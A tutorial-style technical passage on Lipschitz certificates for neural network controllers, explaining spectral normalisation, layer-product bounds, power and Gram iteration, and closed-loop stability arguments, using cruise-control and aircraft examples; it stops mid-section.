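# Certifying neural network controllers with spectral normalisation and Lipschitz bounds

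## What a Lipschitz certificate for a neural controller claims

A neural network controller is a learned function that takes the measured state of a physical system and returns an action, such as a throttle setting or a motor torque. Because no engineer writes this function by hand, it is hard to know in advance how much a small change in the measurement will change the action. A Lipschitz certificate is a proof that the action changes by at most a stated constant times the change in the measurement. Many proofs about feedback systems need such a bound. Spectral normalisation, which rescales a network's weights during training, is a way to get one with little computation.

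The vocabulary comes from control engineering, and a car's cruise control illustrates most of it. *Cruise control* (Murray and Åström, 2019) describes a system that measures the car's speed and adjusts the throttle to keep the speed constant despite disturbances, mainly changes in the road's slope. The car is the plant, the physical or simulated system that the controller acts on. The controller, often called a policy in machine-learning papers, is the function from measured speed to throttle. The plant and controller together form the closed loop, in which the throttle changes the speed and the speed changes the throttle.

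The examples throughout use the same invented numbers. Let e be the deviation from the set speed in metres per second, and u the controller's correction to the throttle as a fraction of full travel. Suppose full throttle adds 2 m/s² of acceleration, extra drag slows the car by 0.1 m/s² for each m/s of excess speed, and the controller applies u = −0.2e. The closed loop then obeys ė = −0.1e + 2(−0.2e) = −0.5e, where ė is the rate of change of e over time, so the deviation decays to zero. A neural controller would replace the formula −0.2e. It usually has many inputs, and its slope cannot be found by inspection.

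### Lipschitz constant, Jacobian and spectral norm

The Lipschitz constant of a function f on a set X is the smallest number L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all x and y in X,

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The cruise controller has L = 0.2, in units of throttle per m/s. The set X is part of the definition: the function x² gets steeper without limit, so it has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line, yet between −3 and 3 its constant is 6.

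A Lipschitz constant also depends on how length is measured. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), a review of the field, defines a separate constant for each pair of input and output norms. A data sheet may limit the error of each sensor separately, while the usual Lipschitz bound uses Euclidean length. If twelve sensors can each be off by 0.01, their combined error in Euclidean length can reach √12 × 0.01, or about 0.035, and the Lipschitz constant must be multiplied by that figure instead of 0.01.

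For a smooth function on a convex set, the Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over the set. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and it gives the best linear approximation to the function at a point. Its spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector, which is the function's steepest slope at that point. The proof adds up slopes along the straight line from x to y, and convexity keeps that line inside the set. Networks with the ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, have kinks where no derivative exists. Luo and colleagues handle these kinks with a generalised gradient, which collects the limits of the derivatives at nearby smooth points.

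In symbols, the spectral norm of a matrix W is

σ(W) = max ‖Wh‖ / ‖h‖ over all vectors h ≠ 0,

and it equals the largest singular value of W. Take the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). It sends the vector (1, 1) to (3, 9), which stretches it from length √2 to length √90, a factor of √45 ≈ 6.71. It sends (1, −1) to (3, −1), a factor of only √5 ≈ 2.24. Every other direction falls between these two, so σ(W) ≈ 6.71, more than any single entry of the matrix. Dividing all the entries by 6.71 leaves a matrix that stretches nothing by more than 1. That division, followed by multiplication with whatever cap the designer chooses, is spectral normalisation.

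A network alternates weight matrices with activations. The Lipschitz constant of two composed functions is at most the product of their constants, so multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers by the slope limits of all the activations gives an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, called the layer-product bound. ReLU has a slope limit of 1. For the sigmoid, Luo and colleagues prove a limit of 1/4, where some earlier work had used 1. Using 1 still gives a valid bound, but each sigmoid layer makes it four times larger than necessary.

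The layer product goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who had found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, credit them with the first upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, as far as they know. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, turned the measurement into a constraint. In a generative adversarial network, one network generates images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Miyato and colleagues normalised only the discriminator, whose training was unstable. They estimated each spectral norm by power iteration, a method of repeated multiplication that takes little computation. Control researchers then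 adopted the technique. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021) include it in the implementation remarks of their tutorial, *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, list sensitivity to measurement noise and the stability of feedback loops during learning among the uses of Lipschitz-bounded networks.

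### Certificate and test

A Lipschitz certificate is a proven upper bound on the steepest slope of the controller over every input in a stated set. Testing on samples gives only a lower bound, because the steepest slope in the sample may be less than the steepest slope in the whole set. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) gives both bounds, the lower from a finite sample and the upper from the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds.

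A network small enough to check by hand shows how much a sampled estimate, the true Lipschitz constant and the product of the layer norms can differ. Let the first layer be the matrix above, followed by ReLU, and let the second layer subtract the second number from the first. The output is ReLU(3x₁) − ReLU(4x₁ + 5x₂). Sampling only inputs with positive x₁ gives slopes of at most √26 ≈ 5.10, however many samples are taken. When x₁ is negative and x₂ is large enough to keep 4x₁ + 5x₂ positive, the first term is zero and the slope is √41 ≈ 6.40, which is the true constant. The product of the layer norms is √45 × √2 ≈ 9.49. This bound holds for all inputs and needs no samples, but it is about 48% larger than the true constant, and Wang and Manchester call such products crude.

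Wang and Manchester, citing Virmaux and Scaman, note that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. No known algorithm does it in a time that stays manageable as the network grows, so the practical choice for networks of useful size is an upper bound.

Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds between 2.75 and 11 for the eight layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, which multiply to about 790,000. They stress that a small enough bound guarantees that there are no harmful inputs, but a large one does not show that any exist. Likewise, a controller that fails to earn a certificate may still be safe, while one that has passed every test may respond sharply to an input nobody tried.

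The stated set matters as much as the bound. If a proof covers speeds from 20 to 40 m/s, it does not apply outside that range, so any claim about the closed loop also requires a proof that the car stays within it.

### Lyapunov functions and gain

A Lipschitz bound on the controller alone does not guarantee that the closed loop is stable. For example, the plant ẋ = x + u, where x is the state and u the action, is unstable without control. If the controller outputs zero at x = 0 and has a Lipschitz constant of 1 or less, the magnitude of u never exceeds that of x, so a state that starts away from zero never gets closer to it. Such a controller certified at L = 0.5 would have a valid certificate, but the state would diverge from any nonzero starting point. Proving stability requires a further argument that connects the controller's Lipschitz bound to the behaviour of the loop.

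One such argument uses a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like function of the state. With the equilibrium (the resting point that the controller should hold) placed at zero, the conditions are

V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and V̇(x) < 0 for every x ≠ 0,

where V̇ is the rate at which V changes along the closed loop's trajectories. The online note *Lyapunov's Method* (2022) gives the mechanical intuition: anyone who knows that a system's energy is strictly decreasing can conclude that it will come to rest, without solving for its motion. For the cruise control V = e² will do, because V̇ = 2eė = −e². With a neural controller the conditions often hold only near the equilibrium, and then the proof covers only part of the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the closed loop returns.

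Gain treats a system as something that turns one signal into another. Write ‖w‖ for the square root of a signal's energy, where the energy is the square of the signal added up over time. For a system that starts at rest, the gain from input w to output z is

γ = the largest value of ‖z‖ / ‖w‖ over all inputs w ≠ 0.

If a disturbance d adds to the car's acceleration, so that ė = −0.5e + d, the gain from d to e is 2. If the controller π has no memory and π(0) = 0, its gain is at most its Lipschitz constant L, because ‖π(x)‖ ≤ L‖x‖ holds at every instant and so still holds when both sides are squared and integrated over time. L can therefore be used to bound the controller's gain in the small-gain condition, which requires the product of the plant and controller gains to be less than one.

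### Which error, and which network

Three things can differ from what the designer assumed: the measured state, the forces acting from outside, and the dynamics model, which is the designer's description of how the plant responds. They enter the loop at different places. If f̂ is the dynamics model, the plant obeys

ẋ = f̂(x, u) + m(x, u) + d, with u = π(x + n),

where n is the error in the measured state, d is the outside disturbance and m is the gap between what the plant does and what the model predicts. The size of m is the model error.

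In the car example, n is the speedometer error. If the speedometer is off by 0.5 m/s, the throttle is off by at most 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which follows from the controller's Lipschitz constant alone. A hill acts as a disturbance d, and a 3 per cent slope decelerates the car at about 0.3 m/s². The derivative of the Lyapunov function is then −e² + 2ed, which is negative whenever the deviation e is more than twice the disturbance, so the car settles within 0.6 m/s of the set speed. Deriving this second bound requires analysing the whole closed loop, including the engine and drag.

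A heavy load is a model error. Doubling the car's mass halves the effect of both throttle and drag, so the loop obeys ė = −0.25e instead of the modelled ė = −0.5e, and the model error is m = 0.25e. In this case the car still returns to its set speed, but more slowly. Unlike the effect of the hill, this error grows with the deviation, and in general it depends on what the controller does. Tsukamoto and colleagues treat the error of a learned component as an external disturbance and bound the distance between the target and learned trajectories. The steady part of their bound is proportional to the error. The same treatment works for a dynamics model, but only with a known limit on m over all the states and actions that the loop can reach, which is much harder to obtain than the steepness of a road.

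The bound may also apply to a network other than the controller. Many designs include a learned dynamics model (called a world model in some papers), a network trained to predict the plant's next state or an unknown force. The Lyapunov function can also be a network, and Wang and Manchester note that several planning and control methods in robotics require such learned stability certificates to have known Lipschitz bounds. The effect of a bound L on each error depends on which network it applies to.

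| Network with bound L | Error in the measured state | Outside disturbance | Error in the dynamics model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | The action shifts by at most L times the error | Limits the reaction once the disturbance has moved the state; a closed-loop proof also needs facts about the plant | Limits the reaction in the same way; the proof also needs a limit on the model error |
| Learned dynamics model | The prediction shifts by at most L times the error | No help, unless the network predicts the disturbance itself | Limits how much the model error can change between checked points, if the plant's own rate of change has a known limit |
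| Lyapunov function | Its value shifts by at most L times the error | The disturbance slows its decrease by at most L times the disturbance's size | The model error slows its decrease by at most L times the error's size |

The entries for the measured state hold without any knowledge of the plant. The entries for disturbances and model error depend on how large the disturbance or error can get. Normalising the network does not provide that bound, so it must come from measurements of the plant or an assumption about it.

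The claim that "the network is 1-Lipschitz, hence the system is robust" is too vague to check. A usable claim about the car would be that, at any speed between 20 and 40 m/s, a speedometer error of up to 0.5 m/s changes the throttle command by at most 0.1. It may also be true that the car returns to its set speed under any load up to twice its empty mass, but that claim concerns model error, and proving it from the controller's Lipschitz constant of 0.2 also requires a model of the car and a bound on that model's error.

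## Enforcing the bound during training

Each factor of the layer-product bound depends on a single weight matrix, so training can keep the bound small by keeping every factor small. This does not require measuring the network's behaviour on any particular input.

### Proof of the layer-product bound

Take a network with k weight matrices W₁, …, Wₖ and an activation between each pair of neighbours. By the chain rule, its Jacobian at the input x is

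J(x) = Wₖ Dₖ₋₁(x) Wₖ₋₁ ⋯ D₁(x) W₁.

Each Dᵢ(x) is a diagonal matrix of the activation function's slopes at layer i's pre-activations. The biases drop out because they are constants. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, write a ReLU network this way, with a diagonal entry of 1 for each neuron active at x and 0 for the rest.

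For two matrices A and B and any vector h, ‖ABh‖ ≤ σ(A)‖Bh‖ ≤ σ(A)σ(B)‖h‖, so the spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms. The spectral norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry in absolute value, which here is at most the activation's slope limit s. Together these give

σ(J(x)) ≤ sᵏ⁻¹ · σ(W₁) ⋯ σ(Wₖ).

The right-hand side does not depend on x, so it bounds the Jacobian everywhere and therefore bounds the Lipschitz constant. If each of the k matrices has a spectral norm of at most c and the activation is ReLU, then L ≤ cᵏ. For example, three matrices capped at 0.5 give L ≤ 0.125, regardless of the training data.

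Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives the same bound without derivatives, so the argument also covers ReLU, which is not differentiable at zero. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) uses this argument in a machine-checked proof.

### Spectral normalisation step by step

In the method of Miyato and colleagues, the optimiser updates a free matrix W, while the network computes with a normalised matrix W̄. Each layer also stores a vector u, random at the start. With a cap c (they use 1), a training step does the following for each layer:

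1. Update the two singular-vector estimates: v ← Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖, then u ← Wv / ‖Wv‖.
2. Estimate the spectral norm as σ̂ = uᵀWv.
3. Set W̄ = c · W / σ̂.
4. Compute the loss with W̄ and use its gradient to update W.

The first item is one round of power iteration. W stretches vectors most along one direction, and multiplying v by W and then by Wᵀ enlarges v's component in that direction more than any other, so v turns towards it. A gradient step changes W only slightly, so the old u is a good starting point for the next round. Miyato and colleagues found that one round per training step was enough for their purpose.

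The earlier matrix W, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), has spectral norm √45 ≈ 6.708. If the iteration starts from u = (1, 0), the first round gives Wᵀu = (3, 0), so v = (1, 0). Then Wv = (3, 4), which has length 5, so σ̂ = 5 and u = (0.6, 0.8). In the second round Wᵀu = (5, 4), so v ≈ (0.781, 0.625). Then Wv ≈ (2.343, 6.247), and σ̂ ≈ 6.672. With c = 1, dividing W by the first estimate gives a matrix with a true spectral norm of 1.34, and dividing by the second gives one with a norm of 1.005.

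The gradient has to pass through the division, because σ̂ depends on W. With u and v held fixed, uᵀWv is linear in W and its derivative is the matrix uvᵀ. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W̄, the gradient with respect to W is

(c/σ̂) · (G − ⟨G, W/σ̂⟩ uvᵀ),

where the angle brackets mean multiplying two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results. In the example, uvᵀ approaches the matrix with rows (0.22, 0.22) and (0.67, 0.67). Raising the entry 5 to 5.1 therefore raises the norm by about 0.067, and the division then shrinks all the entries by 1 per cent. The subtracted term accounts for this shrinkage. Miyato and colleagues interpret it as a penalty of varying strength that keeps a layer from becoming too sensitive in one direction.

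The norm of the free matrix W is unconstrained. It may be 50 while W̄ has norm 1, so exporting W in place of W̄ loses the bound.

### Underestimated norms and the final check

For a unit vector v, ‖Wv‖² is a weighted average of the squared singular values of W, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The power iteration estimate σ̂ = ‖Wv‖ therefore approaches the spectral norm from below. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) note in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* that an unconverged estimate is always too low. As a result, the norm of W̄, c · σ(W)/σ̂, is at least c and usually a little more.

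The size of the shortfall depends on the singular values. In each round, the component of v in the wrong direction, relative to the component in the correct direction, is multiplied by the square of the ratio of the second singular value to the first. That factor is 1/9 in the example, but when the two singular values are nearly equal, v turns towards the correct direction very slowly. A start exactly orthogonal to the correct direction never converges to it. From u = (3, −1)/√10, the example returns √5 ≈ 2.24 in every round. Miyato and colleagues point out that a random start has zero probability of being exactly orthogonal.

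Reusing u can bring the problem back. A batch-normalisation layer multiplies each feature by its own factor. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) found that the stored vector for such a layer settled on a single feature and stayed there however much the other parameters changed. If the factors are 2 and 1, the vector settles on the first feature, and the estimate remains 2 even if training later raises the second factor to 3. To prevent this, they added a small perturbation to the vector in every round.

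Miyato and colleagues tracked the spectral norms of seven convolutional layers during training. Most stayed within 0.05 of the target of 1, though two were off by more than 0.1 early on. That is accurate enough to stabilise an image generator, but not to certify a bound of L = 1. If all seven norms were 1.05, their product would be 1.41, which is 41 per cent above the certified bound.

For these reasons cᵏ is only a target for training. The certificate should use a bound computed from the exported matrices, by running a full singular value decomposition of each in double precision, rounding its largest singular value up, and multiplying the results. This takes very little time for layers of a few hundred neurons. If the product exceeds the target by some factor, dividing the last matrix by that factor brings it back to the target, but this changes the controller slightly, so it needs testing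 again. Converting the matrices to a lower numerical precision also changes them, so the bound has to be computed after conversion.

The decomposition has rounding errors of its own. Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It replaces a matrix M by MᵀM, which squares every singular value, and repeats this n times. It then takes the Frobenius norm of the result (the square root of the sum of all squared entries) and undoes the squaring with a 2ⁿ-th root. The Frobenius norm is never less than the spectral norm, and repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the sum. For the example matrix, whose norm is 6.7082, the two methods give:

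| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0000 | 6.7288 |
| 2 | 6.6718 | 6.7083 |
| 3 | 6.7077 | 6.7082 |

In practice, power iteration run to convergence can come very close to the true spectral norm. Leino and colleagues (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, tried between 1 and 10 rounds per update while training image classifiers, then ran the method to convergence before reporting results. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, Tobler and colleagues' verified program certified 95.74% of test images, compared with 95.76% for the Leino implementation.

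A bug in how the Leino code handled small weights did far more damage. Tobler and colleagues triggered it by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next, which leaves the product of norms essentially unchanged. The code then returned Lipschitz constants that were much too small. It reported that 98.42% of test images were both correctly classified and robust to changes of size 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks of that size on 8,682 of the 10,000 images. Anyone judging a certificate would do well to recompute the norms with separate code.

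Even with exact norms, a Lipschitz bound assumes real-number arithmetic, but a deployed controller rounds. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, observes that the rounded network is not a Lipschitz function, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. In ordinary 32-bit classifiers, he found false certificates only for input changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, but at 16 bits the range was 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³. Large biases increase the rounding error without affecting the Lipschitz bound. When he added 10⁶ to every neuron of the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer, accuracy hardly changed, but 24 of the 9,549 certified test images had a counterexample at the standard radius.

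Murray keeps the exact network's Lipschitz constant, L, and bounds the rounding error separately. If a controller's computed action is never more than δ from the exact one, two measurements a distance d apart give actions at most L·d + 2δ apart. For a 32-bit controller with ordinary weights, δ should be negligible, but this still needs to be checked.

### Normalising always, clipping and penalising

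Dividing by σ̂ at every step sets each layer's norm to the cap, so it also enlarges layers that would have stayed below it. Gouk and colleagues change a matrix only when it exceeds the cap λ. After each gradient update they replace W by

W / max(1, σ(W)/λ),

which leaves a matrix with a smaller norm alone. Suppose three layers would have norms of 6.7, 0.8 and 0.3, and the cap is 1. Constant normalisation gives 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, while clipping gives 1 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The final check can then certify the smaller number. Clipping seems the better default for a controller, since it lets a layer be less sensitive than the budget allows. It relies on the same power iteration, however, and so has the same shortfall.

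Yoshida and Miyato's method adds a penalty to the loss, (λ/2) Σ σ(Wᵢ)², where λ is now the weight of the penalty. Its gradient for each matrix is λσuvᵀ, which pushes down only the largest singular value. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of all squared singular values and so shrinks every direction. Yoshida and Miyato wanted classifiers that do better on new data and did not aim for any particular norm. Training can still produce a steeper network if its better fit to the data outweighs the penalty.

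Gouk and colleagues also object that the penalty adds the squared norms, while the Lipschitz bound multiplies the norms. If two layers each have norm 3, the sum of squares is 18 and the product of the norms is 9. Changing the norms to 4.2 and 1 raises the sum of squares to 18.64 but lowers the product to 4.2. A network trained with the penalty can still be certified from its final norms, but nobody knows before training what the bound will be.

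Gouk and colleagues compared the two methods on image classification. On CIFAR-10, one standard architecture reached 88.98% accuracy with clipping, 87.30% with the penalty, and 88.39% with no regularisation. These differences are small and concern accuracy, so they are weak evidence about which method makes the better controller. Other designs, such as the orthogonal and Sandwich layers reviewed in *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), build the cap into the layer's formula.

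### Layers and scalings that break the product

The bound cᵏ assumes a plain chain of matrices and activations with known slopes. Many networks contain something else.

A convolutional layer slides a small filter over an image, and the matrix that represents this operation is far larger than the filter. Miyato and colleagues, like Yoshida and Miyato, reshape the filter's weights into a small matrix and normalise that, but its spectral norm can differ a lot from that of the full matrix. For example, a 3 × 3 filter whose nine entries are all 1/3 has norm 1 when reshaped into a row, so normalisation does not change it. On an image of constant brightness, each output away from the border is the sum of nine pixels divided by 3, which is three times the brightness. The supposedly 1-Lipschitz layer therefore stretches this input by a factor of almost 3, and five such layers in sequence can come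 close to 3⁵ = 243.

For a filter of height h and width w that moves one pixel at a time, the true norm is at most √(hw) times the reshaped norm, because each pixel appears in at most hw filter positions. Multiplying the reshaped norm by √(hw) after training therefore gives a valid but crude bound. Gouk and colleagues instead run power iteration on the actual operation, with a convolution in place of W and a transposed convolution in place of Wᵀ, which accounts for padding and stride. The problem arises for controllers that read camera images, but not for those that read a short list of sensor values.

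**Residual connections.** A residual block adds its input to its output, x + g(x). Gouk and colleagues show that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus that of g. Ten blocks whose inner layers are all capped at 1 have a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Capping each g at 0.1 lowers the bound to 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6. The convex potential layer in Hu's lecture notes (2023), *A Control Perspective on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks, Part I*, avoids this increase by giving g a special form that makes the whole block 1-Lipschitz. The constants also add when a network corrects an existing controller. If the cruise controller's −0.2e stays in place and a network with L = 0.05 adds to it, the combined constant can reach 0.25.

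**Normalisation layers.** After training, batch normalisation multiplies each feature by a fixed number, a learned scale divided by a stored standard deviation. Gouk and colleagues include the largest of these numbers in the product of layer bounds. Layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation of the current input instead, and Brau and colleagues note that its gain grows without limit as that deviation approaches zero. With two features, it maps (0.001, −0.001) to (1, −1) and (−0.001, 0.001) to (−1, 1), which multiplies the distance between them by 1,000. Implementations usually add a small constant to the variance. With a constant of 10⁻⁵, the gain can still reach 1/√10⁻⁵ ≈ 316 before any learned scale, and the product has to include this gain.

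Transformers process a sequence of vectors, called tokens. Dot-product attention replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, using weights that depend on products between them. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. When one token is zero, its weights are uniform, but moving it slightly changes them in proportion to the sizes of the other tokens. The slope of the output with respect to that token therefore grows with the variance of the others. Making the others ten times larger makes the slope a hundred times larger, and since tokens can be arbitrarily large, the slope has no upper bound.

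Capping the weight matrices does not fix this. A bound is possible if the inputs provably stay in a bounded set, or if the designer replaces the dot product. One replacement uses the squared distance between tokens, but its bound gets worse as sequences get longer. Brau and colleagues, who review this method, know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

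**Scaling of inputs and outputs.** Engineers usually divide each measurement by its typical size before it enters the network, and multiply the output by the actuator's range. Both steps change the Lipschitz constant in physical units. Suppose the cruise controller's network has L = 1, its input is the speed deviation divided by 0.5 m/s, and its output is multiplied by 0.4. The controller's constant is then 0.4 × 1 / 0.5 = 0.8 throttle per m/s, four times the 0.2 of the original formula. With several sensors, the input factor is 1 divided by the smallest scale, so one sensor with a narrow range can determine the whole bound. If the network receives the last four readings of one sensor, a constant offset enters four times, which multiplies the bound by √4 = 2.

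These scalings are easy to overlook because they are often in separate code. To check a certificate, a reader needs to know whether the stated constant applies to the network alone or to everything between the sensor and the actuator.

### Dividing the budget among layers

The product of the matrices' spectral norms must not exceed the permitted constant divided by the scaling factors and the activation slopes. If all k matrices have the same cap, it is the k-th root of this limit. To keep the cruise controller within 0.2 throttle per m/s with the scaling above, the network must have L ≤ 0.25, so each matrix in a three-matrix ReLU network is capped at 0.25^(1/3) ≈ 0.63. With sigmoid activations, whose slope is at most 1/4, the two hidden layers contribute a factor of 1/16, and the caps can rise to (16 × 0.25)^(1/3) ≈ 1.59.

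Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2020) state this equal split in a control setting in *Neural Stochastic Contraction Metrics for Learning-based Control and Estimation*. Their network outputs a contraction metric, which acts as a Lyapunov function for the distance between two trajectories. They cap the last matrix separately, because the metric must also stay below a given size. Each tanh neuron outputs at most 1 in magnitude, so a layer of N neurons outputs a vector no longer than √N, and the cap on the last matrix then limits the size of the network's output. They choose the cap for the remaining matrices so that the metric's derivatives meet the conditions of their stability proof.

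For a plain ReLU network, the way the bound is split between layers does not affect which functions the network can represent. Multiplying one layer's weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing the next layer's weights by it, changes neither the output nor the product of norms. The split can still affect how well training goes. It matters more with tanh or sigmoid, since small weights in an early layer keep its neurons in the nearly linear part of their range. If a trainable scale follows the normalised matrix, an arrangement Miyato and colleagues also tried, the learned scales determine the bound, and the certificate must include their final values.

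A Lipschitz bound equal to the slope the task requires may be too small in practice. Gouk and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on a sine wave with a small, fast ripple added. When each layer's Lipschitz constant was capped at 1, the networks failed to follow even the sine wave, although a sine has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. The researchers suspect that the training dynamics were the cause. A designer should expect the trained controller to be less steep than its bound, and should set the bound as high as the stability proof allows.

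### Spectral normalisation in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error, spectral normalisation can also improve performance, a use that has little to do with certificates. *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues, 2021) applied it to networks that learn the value of each action in Atari games. Normalising only the layer before the output raised one standard agent's mean score over 54 games, measured relative to human players, from 358 to 720.

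Dividing by σ̂ also rescales the gradient, as the formula above shows. Gogianu and colleagues recovered most of the gain by changing the parameter updates alone, so smoothness was not its main source. They also recorded the steepest slope of each trained network over 100,000 game states and found that it correlated only weakly with the score. Some normalised networks were steeper than the unnormalised ones and still played better. Normalising every layer made the agents worse. The researchers argue that the true value of an action can change abruptly between similar states, for example when the ball is about to pass the paddle in Pong.

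Normalising only one layer does not usefully bound a network's Lipschitz constant, because the bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants and the others can still grow. The normalised network in these agents also estimates action values, and the agent picks the action with the highest value, so an arbitrarily small change in the input can make the action jump.

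## Turning the bound into a guarantee for the closed loop

Proofs about the closed loop range from one line of arithmetic to optimisation problems that need a numerical solver. The harder proofs can certify controllers that the simple ones cannot.

### A single decision

As in the speedometer example, a sensor error of length ε moves a continuous action, such as a throttle setting, by at most Lε.

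Many controllers instead choose from a short list of actions, such as brake, coast and accelerate. The network scores each action, and the controller takes the one with the highest score. As with the Atari agents, a tiny change in the input can switch the action when the top scores are nearly tied. But the vector of scores has a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the scores can change, so a small enough change in the input can't switch the action when one score is clearly highest.

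Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the scores and M the margin between the highest score and the runner-up. Take the chosen action a and any rival b. The difference between their scores is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 in place a, −1 in place b and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2, and the score vector moves by at most Lε, so the difference changes by at most √2 · Lε. It starts at M or more, so action a stays ahead whenever

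ε < M / (√2 · L).

Bounding the change in each score separately by Lε would give a factor of 2 instead of √2. This is looser than necessary because Lε limits the length of the whole change in the scores, so if one score moves by the full Lε, the others cannot move at all.

Suppose the scores are 2.1 for coasting, 1.4 for accelerating and 0.3 for braking, and L = 2 per m/s. The margin is 0.7 and the radius is 0.7 / 2.83 ≈ 0.25 m/s. A speedometer error of 0.2 m/s cannot change the choice, but an error of 0.5 m/s might.

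The radius depends only on the ratio of M to L. Halving the last layer's weights and biases halves both M and L, so the radius stays the same. A low Lipschitz constant for the scores is therefore evidence of robustness only when compared with the margins in the states that the system visits.

A controller can use the measured state and a bound on the sensor error to check that the error has not changed its action. If the margin at the measurement gives a radius of 0.25 m/s and the speedometer is never off by more than 0.2 m/s, the true speed lies inside the radius and would have led to the same action. The controller can run this check at every step and switch to a cautious default when the radius is smaller than the error bound.

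### Following an error through time

A wrong action changes the next state, so the next measurement starts from a different place. To follow the error, compare two runs of the same plant from the same starting state. One run has a perfect sensor, and the other has a sensor that is off by up to ε at every step. Suppose the plant's next state changes by at most a times any change in the present state, plus b times any change in the action. If δₖ is the distance between the two runs after k steps, their actions differ by at most L(δₖ + ε), so

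δₖ₊₁ ≤ aδₖ + bL(δₖ + ε) = (a + bL)δₖ + bLε.

With a = 0.7, b = 0.1 and L = 2, each step multiplies the previous deviation by at most 0.9, and the sensor error adds at most 0.2ε. These two effects balance at 2ε, so the runs never drift further apart than twice the sensor error. After ten steps, the distance is at most about 1.3ε.

With L = 4 the factor is 1.1, so the bound grows with each step. It is 6.4ε after ten steps and about 466ε after fifty, and there is no finite bound for a run of unlimited length. Such a bound requires a factor below 1, which means L < (1 − 0.7) / 0.1 = 3.

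A controller beyond that limit may still work well. Take the plant x⁺ = 0.7x + 0.1u, where x⁺ is the next state. The controllers u = 4x and u = −4x both have a Lipschitz constant of 4. The first gives x⁺ = 1.1x, which diverges, while the second gives x⁺ = 0.3x, which settles faster than the plant does alone. With the second controller, a sensor error of ε moves the state by at most 0.57ε in the long run. The Lipschitz constant omits the sign of the slope, so a proof that uses only this constant must allow for a controller that pushes the state away from zero. The resulting bound is also loose for controllers that pass. With u = −2x, the long-run deviation is at most 0.4ε, a fifth of the certified 2ε.

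### The small-gain theorem

The step-by-step argument requires a < 1, so every step must bring any two states closer together even without control. Many stable plants do not meet this condition. For example, if x⁺ = Ax and A has the rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), the state always converges to zero, but its length can more than double in a single step. The small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, avoids this requirement by adding up energy over the whole run.

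Connect two systems in a loop, with gains γ₁ and γ₂, and assume that the loop has exactly one solution for every outside input. If γ₁γ₂ < 1, the closed loop also has a finite gain. For the proof, let r₁ and r₂ be the signals that enter from outside, and e₁ and e₂ the total inputs of the two systems. Each total input is the outside signal plus the other system's output, so

‖e₁‖ ≤ ‖r₁‖ + γ₂‖e₂‖ and ‖e₂‖ ≤ ‖r₂‖ + γ₁‖e₁‖.

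Substituting the second inequality into the first and solving for ‖e₁‖ gives

‖e₁‖ ≤ (‖r₁‖ + γ₂‖r₂‖) / (1 − γ₁γ₂).

The inequalities hold for the energy up to any chosen time, so there is no need to assume that the signals die out. For x⁺ = 0.7x + 0.1u, the gain from action to state is 0.1 / (1 − 0.7) = 1/3, so the theorem allows any controller with L < 3, the same limit that the step-by-step argument gives. For the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), the theorem still gives a positive limit, but the step-by-step argument gives none.

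### An aircraft controller with every layer capped

In *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization*, Takase, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2020) used the theorem to choose the caps for spectral normalisation. Their plant is a linear model of the longitudinal motion (pitching, climbing and changing speed) of NASA's Generic Transport Model, a scaled-down airliner. The linear model has a time step of 0.05 seconds and a gain of 30.8. The controller has two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons and therefore three weight matrices. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

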